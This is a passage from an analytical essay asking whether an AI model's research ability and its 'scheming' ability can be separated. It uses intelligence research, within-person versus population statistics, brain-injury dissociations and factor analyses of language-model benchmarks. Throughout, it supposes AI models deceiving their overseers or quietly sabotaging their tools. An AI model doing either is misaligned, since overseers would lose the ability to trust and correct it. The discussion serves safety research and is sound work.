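| Sampling | Delete the 25 bonds both use | 50 bonds to 25 | 50 bonds to 25 |
| Mutual help | Hold A at zero | 1.37 to 0 | 1.37 to 1 |

The correlation before the change is 0.5 in every row. Calling two skills separable is therefore a claim about interventions, while a correlation describes how the skills vary across people without any intervention.

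Spillover, the change in B for each point of change in A, is one way to measure separability. It is 1 if the change acts on the common cause and 0 if it acts on what is specific to A. In the mutual model, directly improving A by one point raises B by 0.27. In the simulation with 16 abilities, it raises each of the others by only about 0.17, because many weak links produce the same correlation as one stronger link. In all these cases, a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that each point of research skill brings half a point of scheming skill.

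The correlation does predict the spillover correctly when bonds are deleted at random. Suppose an experimenter wants to weaken A but cannot tell which of its 50 bonds B also uses, and deletes 25 of them at random. About half of the deleted bonds will be shared, so B loses about a quarter of its bonds while A loses half, and the spillover is about 0.5. An experimenter who could identify the bonds that only A uses could delete those instead and leave B intact. Two skills may therefore be separable even if nobody yet knows how to separate them.

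In the mutual model, the timing of the change could also matter. The equations assume that abilities keep helping each other, so B shrinks back to its own limit when A disappears. But van der Maas and colleagues argue that one ability may need another only while it develops. For instance, short-term memory is essential when a person first learns a skill but may not be needed once the skill is automatic. Someone who lost A as an adult might then keep B at 1.37, while someone who never acquired A would reach only 1.

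A trained model could show a similar difference. If practicing deception helped it get better at research, leaving deception out of its training might make it somewhat worse at research, while removing the deceptive skill afterwards might not. Only experiments on models could show whether this happens.

### Evidence offered to tell the accounts apart

Kovacs and Conway think brain damage, though a crude intervention, provides strong evidence against a single general ability. Damage to one area can impair spatial ability but spare verbal ability, and damage to another can do the reverse. If people used the same general ability for vocabulary tests and for mentally rotating shapes, it is hard to see how an injury could impair only one. Some developmental disorders produce similar patterns.

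Defenders of g have used the same evidence against Thomson. Van der Maas and colleagues recount three objections that Jensen and Eysenck (1987) made to his theory. One is that brain damage should impair many abilities at once if each test draws widely on the pool of bonds. Thomson's theory could still be right if the bonds that one kind of test uses lie close together in the brain, but it gives no reason to expect that. Mutualism fits the evidence more easily, because abilities that developed together need not still depend on each other.

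The other two objections concern which tests correlate. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Tests that seem unrelated, such as visual search and memory search, can correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Kovacs and Conway can explain some of this, because reversing digits demands more of executive processes than repeating them in order. If they are right, a test's apparent subject is a poor guide to what it shares with other tests, and research and scheming may likewise share more or less than they appear to.

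The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next, resembles an intervention on a whole population. According to Kovacs and Conway, scores on reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic have gained only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Whatever raised the reasoning scores did not raise the others as much, even though all these tests correlate positively within a generation. Some defenders of g reply that the gains were not gains in g, which others dispute, but the scores rose unevenly in either case.

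A common cause would be more convincing if somebody could identify it. Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. So far the biological candidates have fallen well short. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g. Jensen later proposed the frequency of brain waves as the cause, but Curry (2021) reports in *g as bridge model* that brain imaging has not supported this idea.

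Working memory is a stronger candidate. Curry puts its correlation with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, at 0.6 to 0.8, but its correlation with g as a whole at only 0.3 to 0.6. There is some evidence that increasing people's working memory also improves their fluid reasoning, which is more informative than another correlation because it comes from an intervention. However, some of the researchers who discovered the correlations think both abilities depend on something else.

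Fluid reasoning correlates almost perfectly with g in many studies. Researchers extract both factors from test scores, so a defender of g who proposes fluid reasoning as the missing variable would still need to explain what causes it. Kovacs and Conway think the correlation is so high because fluid reasoning tests depend mainly on executive processes.

A high loading on g also does not show that an ability causes the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated two sets of abilities. In the first, the last ability strongly influenced all the others, and in the second, all the others strongly influenced the last. The last ability had the highest loading in both. If research skill had a high loading in AI systems, it could be a cause of other abilities or a result of them, and a developer would need to know which before trying to limit it.

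Evidence from childhood somewhat favours mutualism. In a 1949 study, test scores from the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, but the correlation rose during later childhood. Mutualism predicts this because, in the model, a child's early scores depend on starting points and growth rates that don't affect the final level. A strong general factor in infancy would count against the theory.

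Genetic evidence fits mutualism less well. Tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by assuming that the genetic influences on different limits are correlated. They concede that this assumption undermines mutualism, because correlated limits are a weak form of common cause. The correlations they need are small, between 0.01 and 0.09, but they also accept that a full explanation may combine a common cause, sampling and mutualism.

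### The case for a causal g

Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain. Any of Thomson's bonds can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability. In the formula for the correlation, $\sqrt{p_A}$ and $\sqrt{p_B}$ play the same role as the loadings in Spearman's model. Thomson replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs", in Tredoux's words, without explaining how the mind divides a task among them or combines the results. One could object to process overlap theory on similar grounds, since executive processes that nearly every test requires look rather like a general ability with several parts.

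There is also positive evidence for g. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95, so g does not seem to depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses. It also predicts success at school and work. Raven's matrices and vocabulary tests both have high loadings on g, although one uses visual patterns and the other uses words. Tredoux suggests that a sufficiently able mind can turn problems that look different into the same problem, and he sees this happening in AI systems that convert many kinds of input into a common form. If he is right, a model that is good at research might treat deceiving its overseers as another problem of a familiar kind.

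The agreement between batteries is weaker evidence than it seems. Take two batteries of 20 tests in which every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The correlation between the total scores is

$$r = \frac{20 \times 0.5}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} \approx 0.95$$

whether the 0.5 comes from a common cause, from shared bonds or from mutual help. Predicting success at work does not settle the matter either, because a total of many separate useful abilities would predict it too. Tredoux is right that bonds and g give the same formula for correlations. But a surgeon or an engineer could remove some bonds and leave others, which would be impossible if the general ability were a single quantity with no parts.

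Defenders of a causal g have a better answer to the evidence from brain damage. Jensen suggested that g reflects something like speed, which affects every mental process, and is not a process itself. Similarly, if the voltage in a house drops, the lamp dims and the fan slows down, but breaking the lamp does not affect the fan. Such a g would explain both why abilities correlate across people and why an injury can destroy just one of them. Nobody has ruled it out, and it needs fewer assumptions than a network of abilities that all influence each other.

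This version of g also makes it easier to believe that research and scheming are separable, because damaging one skill need not affect the other, but it predicts that changing the shared property will affect both. In AI systems, network size may be such a property. If so, a developer who improves a model's research ability by enlarging the whole network should expect it to get better at scheming too. Training the model on more research problems might improve its scheming much less.

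## Differences between people and structure inside one person

The explanations of g described above mostly assume that everyone's mind works the same way, so that one set of equations fits each person. If people's minds differ in structure, a correlation across people may not describe any of them. Even if everyone's mind works the same way, two quantities can rise together within each person and still be negatively correlated across people.

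Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, give an imaginary example in which drinking more coffee makes every person more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and low mood. People who drink a lot of coffee could still be less neurotic on average than people who drink little, perhaps because anxious people avoid it. A survey would then find that coffee drinkers are calmer, but anyone who took up coffee to calm down would feel worse. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

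AI models could show the same reversal. Here are invented scores for three models, which a developer tested early and late in training.

| Model | Research, early | Research, late | Scheming, early | Scheming, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 30 | 35 |

Training raised every model's research score by 10 points and its scheming score by 5. Yet across the three models the correlation between research and scheming is −1, both early and late, because a model that is 20 points better at research is 20 points worse at scheming. Someone who saw only the late scores might conclude that research skill reduces scheming skill. If a developer then trained model B until its research score rose from 70 to 90, the line through the three models would predict a fall in its scheming score from 55 to 35. If B's two scores kept rising in the same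 ratio as before, its scheming score would rise to 65.

### Why the two patterns can differ

Any score can be split into a system's own average and its distance from that average on a particular occasion. For person or model $i$ at time $t$,

$$x_{it} = \mu_i + d_{it}$$

The averages $\mu_i$ of two skills can be related in one way and the deviations $d_{it}$ in another. If the deviations don't depend on the averages, a round of tests that measures everyone once picks up both:

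$$\text{covariance across people} = \text{covariance of the averages} + \text{typical covariance within a person}$$

The covariance across all six pairs of scores in the table is −254.2. Differences between the models' averages contribute −266.7, and changes within the models contribute +12.5. The first contribution is much larger in size, so the overall correlation is −0.90 even though both scores rose together within every model.

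When stable differences between people are large, testing everyone once reveals very little about how skills vary together within a person. Suppose people's averages on two skills each have a standard deviation of 3 and correlate at −0.5, and their day-to-day deviations from those averages each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across people is −0.36 if the deviations correlate at +0.9 in everyone, and −0.54 if they correlate at −0.9. A researcher who tested each person once would find a moderate negative correlation either way, and could not tell which case was true without knowing the correlation of the averages.

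The reversal can also go in the other direction. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than poor ones, so speed and errors are negatively correlated across people. But if any one typist hurries, they make more mistakes. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, suggest that this happens when two kinds of performance draw on the same resource. People with more of the resource tend to do better at both, but each person has to divide what they have, so improving one worsens the other. Their other example is scientific publishing. Researchers who publish more are also more likely to produce outstanding results, but the hours a researcher spends publicising old work are not available for new work.

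Differences in training budgets could make two AI capabilities correlate positively across models even if they trade off within each model. A company with more computing power might produce models that are better at both research and deception, but within a fixed budget, extra training on one skill would leave less for the other.

### When a population pattern applies to one person

The psychologist Peter Molenaar set out the general argument in a 2004 manifesto. According to *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024), he showed that statistical results for a population and for its members match only under conditions that psychological processes are unlikely to meet. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three conditions, which allow progressively more to carry over between the population and its members.

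Local homogeneity means the same measurement structure describes how each person's scores vary over time. If Ana's scores on six tests rise and fall from week to week with a single factor, Ben's must too, with the same loadings.

Measurement invariance means that a score depends on the ability that the test is supposed to measure, and on nothing else that differs systematically between people or occasions. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, give the formal definition:

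$$f(Y \mid Z = z) = f(Y \mid Z = z,\ X = x)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of scores, $Z$ is the ability, and $X$ is any other variable, such as who took the test or when. The equation means that among people with the same ability, the distribution of scores does not depend on $X$. If two models are equally good at research but the test questions were in one model's training data, that model will score higher, and invariance fails.

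Ergodicity is the strictest condition. It means that following one person for long enough gives the same statistical results as testing a large enough population once. For this to hold, every person must follow the same laws of change, and each person's averages and other statistics must stay constant over time. A gas comes close to this because its particles differ only in position and momentum, but people do not. If IQ scores were ergodic and a fifth of people scored above 115, every person would score above 115 a fifth of the time. Stable differences between people therefore rule out ergodicity. Changing averages also rule it out, so neither a developing child nor a model in training can be ergodic.

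| Conditions that hold | What carries over from the population to one person |
|---|---|
| Local homogeneity, measurement invariance and ergodicity | Everything in the statistical model |
| Local homogeneity and measurement invariance | The number of factors and their loadings, but not the averages, variances or correlations of the factors |
| Local homogeneity only | Ordinarily nothing, except by accident |
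| None | Nothing, because the structures do not match |

The three invented models satisfy local homogeneity because each gains 5 points of scheming for every 10 points of research. A single factor with loadings in the ratio 2 to 1 describes all three. But if the models differed only in their level on that factor, a model 20 points ahead in research would be 10 points ahead in scheming, and it is actually 20 points behind. Something else must separate the models, so measurement invariance, which would have ruled out this reversal, fails.

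The second row of the table also supports a weaker inference than it may seem to. Even if research and scheming each had several tests, and the same two factors appeared in every model and in the population, the correlation between the factors would still not carry over from the population to a single model. People who ask whether the skills rise together want to know that correlation.

### A clean factor from people with nothing in common

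Even if a single factor fits the scores of thousands of people very well, this does not show that each person has the same structure. Borsboom and colleagues describe a 1997 simulation in which Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade created artificial people whose scores varied over time, and gave each person a different structure. One person's scores might depend on a single factor and another's on two, three or four, and each person had their own loadings and amount of random error. When the researchers analysed differences between these people in the usual way, a single factor was enough to fit the data.

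But a single factor did not fit most of the simulated people's own scores over time, and for the people it did fit, the loadings differed from the population's. In a later simulation, Molenaar compared each person's factor scores from the population model with those from that person's own data over time. The correlations were low, and some were negative.

This is possible because differences between people depend partly on each person's average scores, and the structure of a person's fluctuations over time does not determine those averages. If people with higher averages on one test also tend to have higher averages on the others, a general factor will appear across people however each person's scores fluctuate. Hamaker and colleagues showed in 2007 that a simulated population in which everyone has the same single factor can produce differences between people of any complexity, depending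 on the averages chosen. The number of factors found across people is therefore not evidence of the number within each person.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the strength of the evidence from differences between people about structure within them is "nil". That is right for the statistical fit alone, but too strong if there are already good grounds to think that people are alike in the relevant way. Height, for example, explains both why some people can reach higher shelves than others and why a growing child reaches higher each year. Nobody needs a time series to believe this, because it is obvious how height affects reach. There is no equally clear account of how g, or any general factor in AI models, would affect performance.

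### Two descriptions of a car

Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the difference with two teams of extraterrestrials who come to study cars. One team examines a few cars closely and finds a system for storing fuel, another for burning it, a cooling system and a transmission. The other team watches many cars, records how they differ, and concludes that "sportiness", "reliability" and "luxuriousness" summarise most of the differences.

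Both teams are right, and their findings are loosely related, since sporty cars may have more cylinders and fewer seats. But sportiness is not a part that a mechanic could remove, and the second team's list would omit the cooling system if every car had one that worked equally well. Making a car sportier would mean changing particular parts, such as the engine or the seats. Changing the engine would also affect fuel use much more than changing the seats would, which no one could tell from the car's sportiness alone.

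"Research skill" and "scheming skill" may be descriptions of the second kind. They summarise how well a system does on a group of tasks, which is useful for comparing systems. A developer who wants to know whether scheming skill will rise with research skill needs something more like the first team's findings.

### How far people differ from the group

These arguments show that patterns across people and patterns within one person can differ, but not that they usually do. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared the two in six existing datasets in which people had repeatedly answered questions or worn heart monitors. They calculated a correlation over time for each person. They also calculated the correlation across people, using one measurement from each person, and repeated this for many such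 cross-sections.

In one dataset, 78 people rated their mood by phone four times a day for 30 days. Of these, 43 had an anxiety disorder, depression or both. In the table, "within" is the average of the 78 individual correlations, and "across" is the average over the cross-sections. Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure.

| Pair of ratings | Within people | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and anhedonia | 0.47 | 0.75 |
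| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 | 0.46 |

In other datasets the averages were closer. In one study, the correlation between positive and negative feelings was −0.33 within people and −0.26 between people. In another, it was −0.58 within people and −0.50 between people. By Fisher and colleagues' count, the averages agreed in four of nine comparisons and disagreed in five.

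Even when the averages agreed, individuals varied widely around them. The individual correlations were two to four times as spread out as the correlations from the cross-sections. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a group's cross-sections all contained the same people and should therefore produce similar correlations. The spread among individuals is still too large to be chance. The individual correlations between depressed mood and anhedonia had a standard deviation of 0.23, while random error in about 130 ratings per person would produce roughly 0.07. Removing the tendency of one rating to resemble the last barely changed the observed spread. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a discussion of these results, highlights fear and avoidance as a striking case. The two were positively correlated in every cross-section, but some people showed no relation between them, and a few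 were apparently more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

### g from day to day

People differ in how their moods fit together, which is perhaps unsurprising given that moods change by the hour. Mental abilities might fit together more similarly from person to person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 come to a laboratory about 100 times over roughly six months. At each visit, participants did nine tasks, three each for perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory. The speed tasks included deciding quickly whether two strings of digits were identical, the episodic memory tasks included recalling a list of words in order, and the working memory tasks included keeping four numbers in mind while adding to them and subtracting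 from them.

The researchers could therefore calculate correlations between tasks in two ways, across people and across days for each person. They measured the difference between two tables of correlations using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical tables. On average, a person's table differed from the table across people by 5.90. If everyone had shared the structure found across people, random error would have produced a difference of about 0.85, and none of the 101 participants' results were statistically compatible with that figure. For comparison, treating speed, episodic memory and working memory as three unrelated abilities would have changed the table across people by only 0.80, while treating them as a single ability would have changed it by 11.36.

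The general factor was much weaker within people. Schmiedek and colleagues added up how strongly the nine tasks contributed to the largest dimension in each table, on a scale where 3 means that all nine contribute equally. The total was 2.93 across people and averaged 2.08 within them. Part of the within-person average came from practice, since people slowly got better at most of the tasks. When the researchers removed these slow trends and kept only the day-to-day fluctuations, the average fell to 1.06.

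They also tried to predict a person's score on one task from the same person's scores on the other eight that day. Correlations from the person's own history worked best. After slow trends were removed, correlations across people were no more useful for almost all the tasks than guessing the person's usual score.

Working memory, however, was practically identical to the general factor both within and across people. Von Oertzen and colleagues, who analysed the same data with another method, found that roughly half of the structure was shared between the two levels, beyond what one would expect by chance. They scored each dimension of performance from −1 (exists only within people) to 1 (exists only between them). The general factor had the highest value, 0.31. After rescaling, about 66 per cent of the variation along it came from differences between people and 34 per cent from changes within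 them. The dimension with the lowest value, −0.54, mostly contrasted speed with numbers and speed with words. A person who did unusually well at one on a given day tended to do worse at the other, but this trade-off did not appear across people.

A defender of g can reply that the theory predicts this. If g is a stable property of each person, such as the efficiency of their neurons, it will hardly change from one day to the next, so it cannot make that person's scores rise and fall together. Daily changes would then reflect sleep, mood and effort. Schmiedek and colleagues similarly suggest that people who repeat the same tasks for months may switch strategies, or save their effort on a bad day for the tasks they like.

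This reply is a good defence of g, and Borsboom and colleagues accept its logic. If ability were perfectly constant and daily deviations were pure error, the correlations within a person would all be zero. But in that case the daily data cannot show what causes g, and the correlations across people already could not show how one person's mind is organised. The defence therefore rests on an assumption that nobody has tested. Borsboom and colleagues also point out that children often master grammar or a new rule in sudden jumps, which is some evidence against thinking of development as a climb along one scale.

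The slow trends resemble the training of an AI model more than the daily ups and downs do. With the trends included, scores on the tasks rose together more, as they might in a model that is improving at everything. This does not show that any task depended on another, because practising nine tasks for six months will raise scores on all nine even if each improves on its own. Scores that rise together while a model trains are ambiguous in the same way, and researchers could resolve the ambiguity only by changing one skill directly.

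### Whether a cause must act inside individuals

Some philosophers think the gap between the two levels is narrower than this. In 2015 Naftali Weinberger argued that anyone who says g causes test scores is already making a claim about individuals. He relied on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. According to Borsboom's (2015) summary in *What is causal about individual differences?*, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. So if differences in g cause differences in scores, then changing John's intelligence would change John's scores.

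Borsboom replied that a position on g is relative, like a place in a race. If John is one standard deviation above average, his score on g is 1. Making John less able would reduce it to 0, but so would leaving John alone and raising everyone else by one standard deviation, because his new score would be

$$g_{\text{John}} = \frac{1 - 1}{1} = 0$$

Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey as the winner of the 2014 Tour de France. He could have lost it without riding any slower, if somebody else had ridden faster. IQ is also relative, so John's IQ would fall if he did worse on the test or if other people did better, but only the first change would alter anything inside John.

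The reply is logically valid, and it shows that a causal claim about differences need not be a claim about mechanisms. But Borsboom finds this way of thinking unsatisfying and doesn't recommend it. He notes that searching for genes for intelligence makes little sense if intelligence is only a position in a ranking.

A claim only about how systems differ from one another would be even less satisfying for AI. Suppose several stronger models come out and an older model drops from the top of a ranking for deception to the middle. It can still deceive the same overseers as easily as before. An overseer cares about what a model can do and what would change that, so a claim that research skill brings scheming skill with it has to be about individual systems, as Weinberger thought, and needs evidence from them.

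Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that differences between people don't directly reveal the structure within one person, but they point out that scientists have often learned about one level from the other. Researchers established that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers. In the other direction, case studies of individuals who practised for thousands of hours showed how people can come to differ greatly from one another.

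The link, in their view, goes through a theory precise enough for someone to calculate what it implies at both levels. Typing is simple enough to show how this works. Let $a$ be a typist's ability and $h$ how much they are hurrying at the moment, both measured from the average and unrelated to each other. Suppose that

$$\text{speed} = a + h \qquad\qquad \text{errors} = h - a$$

For any one typist, $a$ is fixed, so speed and errors rise together whenever $h$ does. If a researcher tests many typists once each, the correlation is

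$$r = \frac{\mathrm{var}(h) - \mathrm{var}(a)}{\mathrm{var}(h) + \mathrm{var}(a)}$$

If ability has a variance of 4 and hurry a variance of 1, the correlation across typists is −0.6. The same two equations explain both the positive relation within each typist and the negative one across typists. The data also count against versions of the theory in which hurry varies more than ability, because those versions could not produce a correlation of −0.6.

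Borsboom and Haslbeck acknowledge that this kind of inference is weaker than reading the answer directly from the data. Many theories will usually fit the same data, as they do for the correlations among mental tests. But human correlations still have a modest use in testing theories. Someone with a precise theory of how research and deception work in a mind could check whether it predicts the correlations found in people, and discard it if it does not. People who argue from the positive manifold, or from the example of the awkward scientist, have rarely had such a theory.

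### Brain injury and developmental conditions

Illness and injury can change one person's mind far more than a bad night's sleep does, and they sometimes affect reasoning and social understanding very differently. Evidence from these cases does not depend on correlations across people, so most of the objections above do not apply to it.

In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. His IQ remained well above average, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested what he knew about social situations. He could think of ways to handle them, foresee the consequences and reason about moral dilemmas as well as healthy people could. His difficulty was using this knowledge in his own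 life. Judging his social ability from his conduct would have underestimated what he could work out, and judging a model's scheming skill from how it usually behaves is the same mistake.

Other patients have trouble understanding what someone else thinks. Francesca Happé and colleagues reported in 1999 that people who had had a stroke in the right half of the brain struggled with stories and cartoons that depended on what a character thought, and did better with similar material that did not. In 2004 Chris Bird and colleagues described the reverse in a woman with extensive damage to the middle of both frontal lobes, who did badly on tests of planning and memory but had no significant difficulty working out what other people believed.

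Some patients fail only tests of social understanding, and others fail only tests of reasoning. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, and they give it much more weight than a dissociation in one direction, which can appear merely because one test is harder than the other. Suppose both abilities used a single capacity, and that the social tests needed 70 units of it and the reasoning tests only 50. An injury that cut the capacity from 100 to 60 would make a patient fail only the social tests, so the two abilities would look separate. But no injury to that capacity could make a patient fail only the reasoning tests.

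Developmental conditions provide similar evidence. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a scene in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The children had to predict where Sally would look for it when she came back. Sixteen of 20 autistic children gave the wrong answer, while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome gave the right one, although the autistic children had the higher average mental age. In 1999 Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome, now classed as part of autism. All three had difficulty judging thoughts and feelings from photographs of people's eyes, but none had difficulty with problems about how physical objects behave.

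These cases come close to the stereotype of the brilliant but awkward scientist. They show that it can fit a real person, but not that it fits scientists or autistic people in general. Many autistic people pass false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test.

In 1992, Beate Sodian and Uta Frith tested abilities closer to scheming. Autistic children had to keep a sweet from a puppet thief. Most could lock the box to keep the thief out, but far fewer could tell the thief that an open box was locked. Scheming involves both sabotage and deception, and in these children sabotage was largely intact while deception was badly impaired. So scheming skill may consist of abilities that can fail separately, and a model could be poor at lying to its overseers but good at quietly breaking their tools.

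Evidence for the reverse developmental pattern is weaker. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, usually have a low IQ and severe difficulty with spatial tasks, but they are sociable, talkative and good at recognising faces. Researchers once thought their social understanding was intact. In 2000, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with the syndrome were relatively good at reading emotions from faces, but no better than other children with learning difficulties at working out what someone falsely believes. Friendliness is also a poor guide to skill at manipulation, since many people with Williams syndrome trust strangers too easily.

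Together, these cases are good evidence that reasoning and social understanding are at least partly separable in the human mind. They are better evidence than any correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism, because they show how an injury changes one person rather than how people differ from each other. However, the tests measure only basic social understanding, which is necessary for skilled deception but far from sufficient. Researchers also tend to publish cases in which patients lose one ability and keep the other, while patients who lose both attract less attention. Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities use separate parts. In 1995 David Plaut described a small artificial network that had learned to connect written words with their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired its performance on abstract words, and severe damage to another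 set mostly impaired its performance on concrete words, although neither set was devoted to either kind of word.

Whether an injury can impair one ability and spare another depends on where the brain carries them out. A stroke destroys the tissue that one artery supplies, and a surgeon removing a tumour also removes tissue next to it. If neurons for reasoning were mixed evenly with neurons for understanding other people, no stroke could damage just one set. Human brains are organised in broadly similar ways because people share most of their genes and much of their early experience. A language model's organisation comes from its design, its training text and the procedure that adjusts its weights, and none of these has to reproduce the human arrangement. The two skills might be further apart in a model than in a brain, or so thoroughly mixed that nobody could remove one without damaging the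 other.

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a genetic condition changes how a child's whole brain develops, rather than removing one piece from an otherwise normal mind. An autistic physicist may have learned to deal with people by explicit reasoning where others rely on intuition. So the fact that someone can grow up with great scientific ability and poor social intuition does not show that removing an adult scientist's social intuition would leave their scientific ability intact.

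## Correlations across populations of AI models

Brain injuries and developmental conditions show which human abilities can be impaired while others are spared, but an AI model's abilities need not separate in the same way. Researchers can avoid the comparison with people by giving many AI models the same tests and calculating how the scores correlate across models. This removes the last step of the inference, from human minds to machines, but correlations across models still may not describe the structure within any one of them.

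Most of the data come from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models.

### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Reasoning correlated 0.51 with comprehension and 0.22 with language modelling. The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, but a second method that copes better with small samples found much the same factors.

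Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found something more like human g. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance. They give corresponding figures for people of 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50 per cent.

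Some of that gap probably comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain little random error. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrower than a human one, with no spatial tests. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the test, which is normal practice but may have raised the correlations a little.

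Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks. The factors included long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. All eight reappeared when the researchers left out a random 30 per cent of the models. Some tasks that look quite different shared a factor, such as summarising a text faithfully and solving maths problems, perhaps because both require exactness.

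Eight factors and one general factor need not conflict, because the same correlations can be described in more than one way. Take two maths tests and two reading tests, and suppose there are two unrelated skills. Each maths test has a loading of 0.8 on the first skill and 0.4 on the second, and each reading test has the reverse. When factors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings:

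$$\text{maths with maths} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

$$\text{maths with reading} = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

Now suppose instead that all four tests load 0.85 on one general ability, and that the maths tests load 0.28 and the reading tests −0.28 on a second factor. The correlation is 0.85² + 0.28², or 0.80, between tests of the same subject and 0.85² − 0.28², or 0.64, between maths and reading tests, the same as before. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors were uncorrelated and favoured solutions that tie each factor to a few tasks. This tends to split up a general factor, so their result is weak evidence against one.

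*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at tasks such as operating a computer and badly at vision and advanced maths. The author was puzzled by this pattern until a colleague said it described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

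The analysis required a score for every model on every benchmark, but many were missing. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models. This probably made the first component look somewhat stronger than it was, because a model that was unusually bad at an untested task would have been given a score typical of similar models.

Epoch AI has also published rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (In its notes on method, Epoch AI counts 15 benchmarks and reverses the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) Some pairs had only five models in common, and with so few models even a rank correlation of 0.9 could be due to chance.

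### Whether the general factor is weakening

The general factor may have changed as developers adopted new methods. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, then divided the models into four periods. The table gives his results for four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
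|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise. Some built models that reason at length before answering, and these did especially well at hard maths and science.

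The fall from 92 to 64 per cent is weak evidence of a real change. If the true correlation between two benchmarks were still 0.90, the correlation in a sample of four models would fall between about −0.45 and nearly 1 in 95 per cent of cases. Krakauer says that the apparent second factor in the last period cannot be confirmed statistically, and he could not apply his usual significance test to so few models. He puts more trust in the previous step, a fall from 92 to 77 per cent on a battery with a fifth benchmark, but that compares one group of seven models with another.

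Range restriction could also lower the correlations, even if the models' abilities were organised as before. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models when they approach a perfect score. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the second and third periods, so the better models had less room to differ.

It is also hard to compare these percentages with those from larger batteries. If $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

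$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

When $r$ is 0.5, the share is 62.5 per cent for four tests and 51 per cent for forty. Krakauer's figures are higher than Epoch AI's partly because he used fewer benchmarks.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs. After he subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores of 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that being better at one thing comes at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. It works rather like measuring each score from the model's own average, and if one of five such differences is positive, at least one other must be negative. For $k$ benchmarks that are all equally correlated, the correlation after subtraction is always

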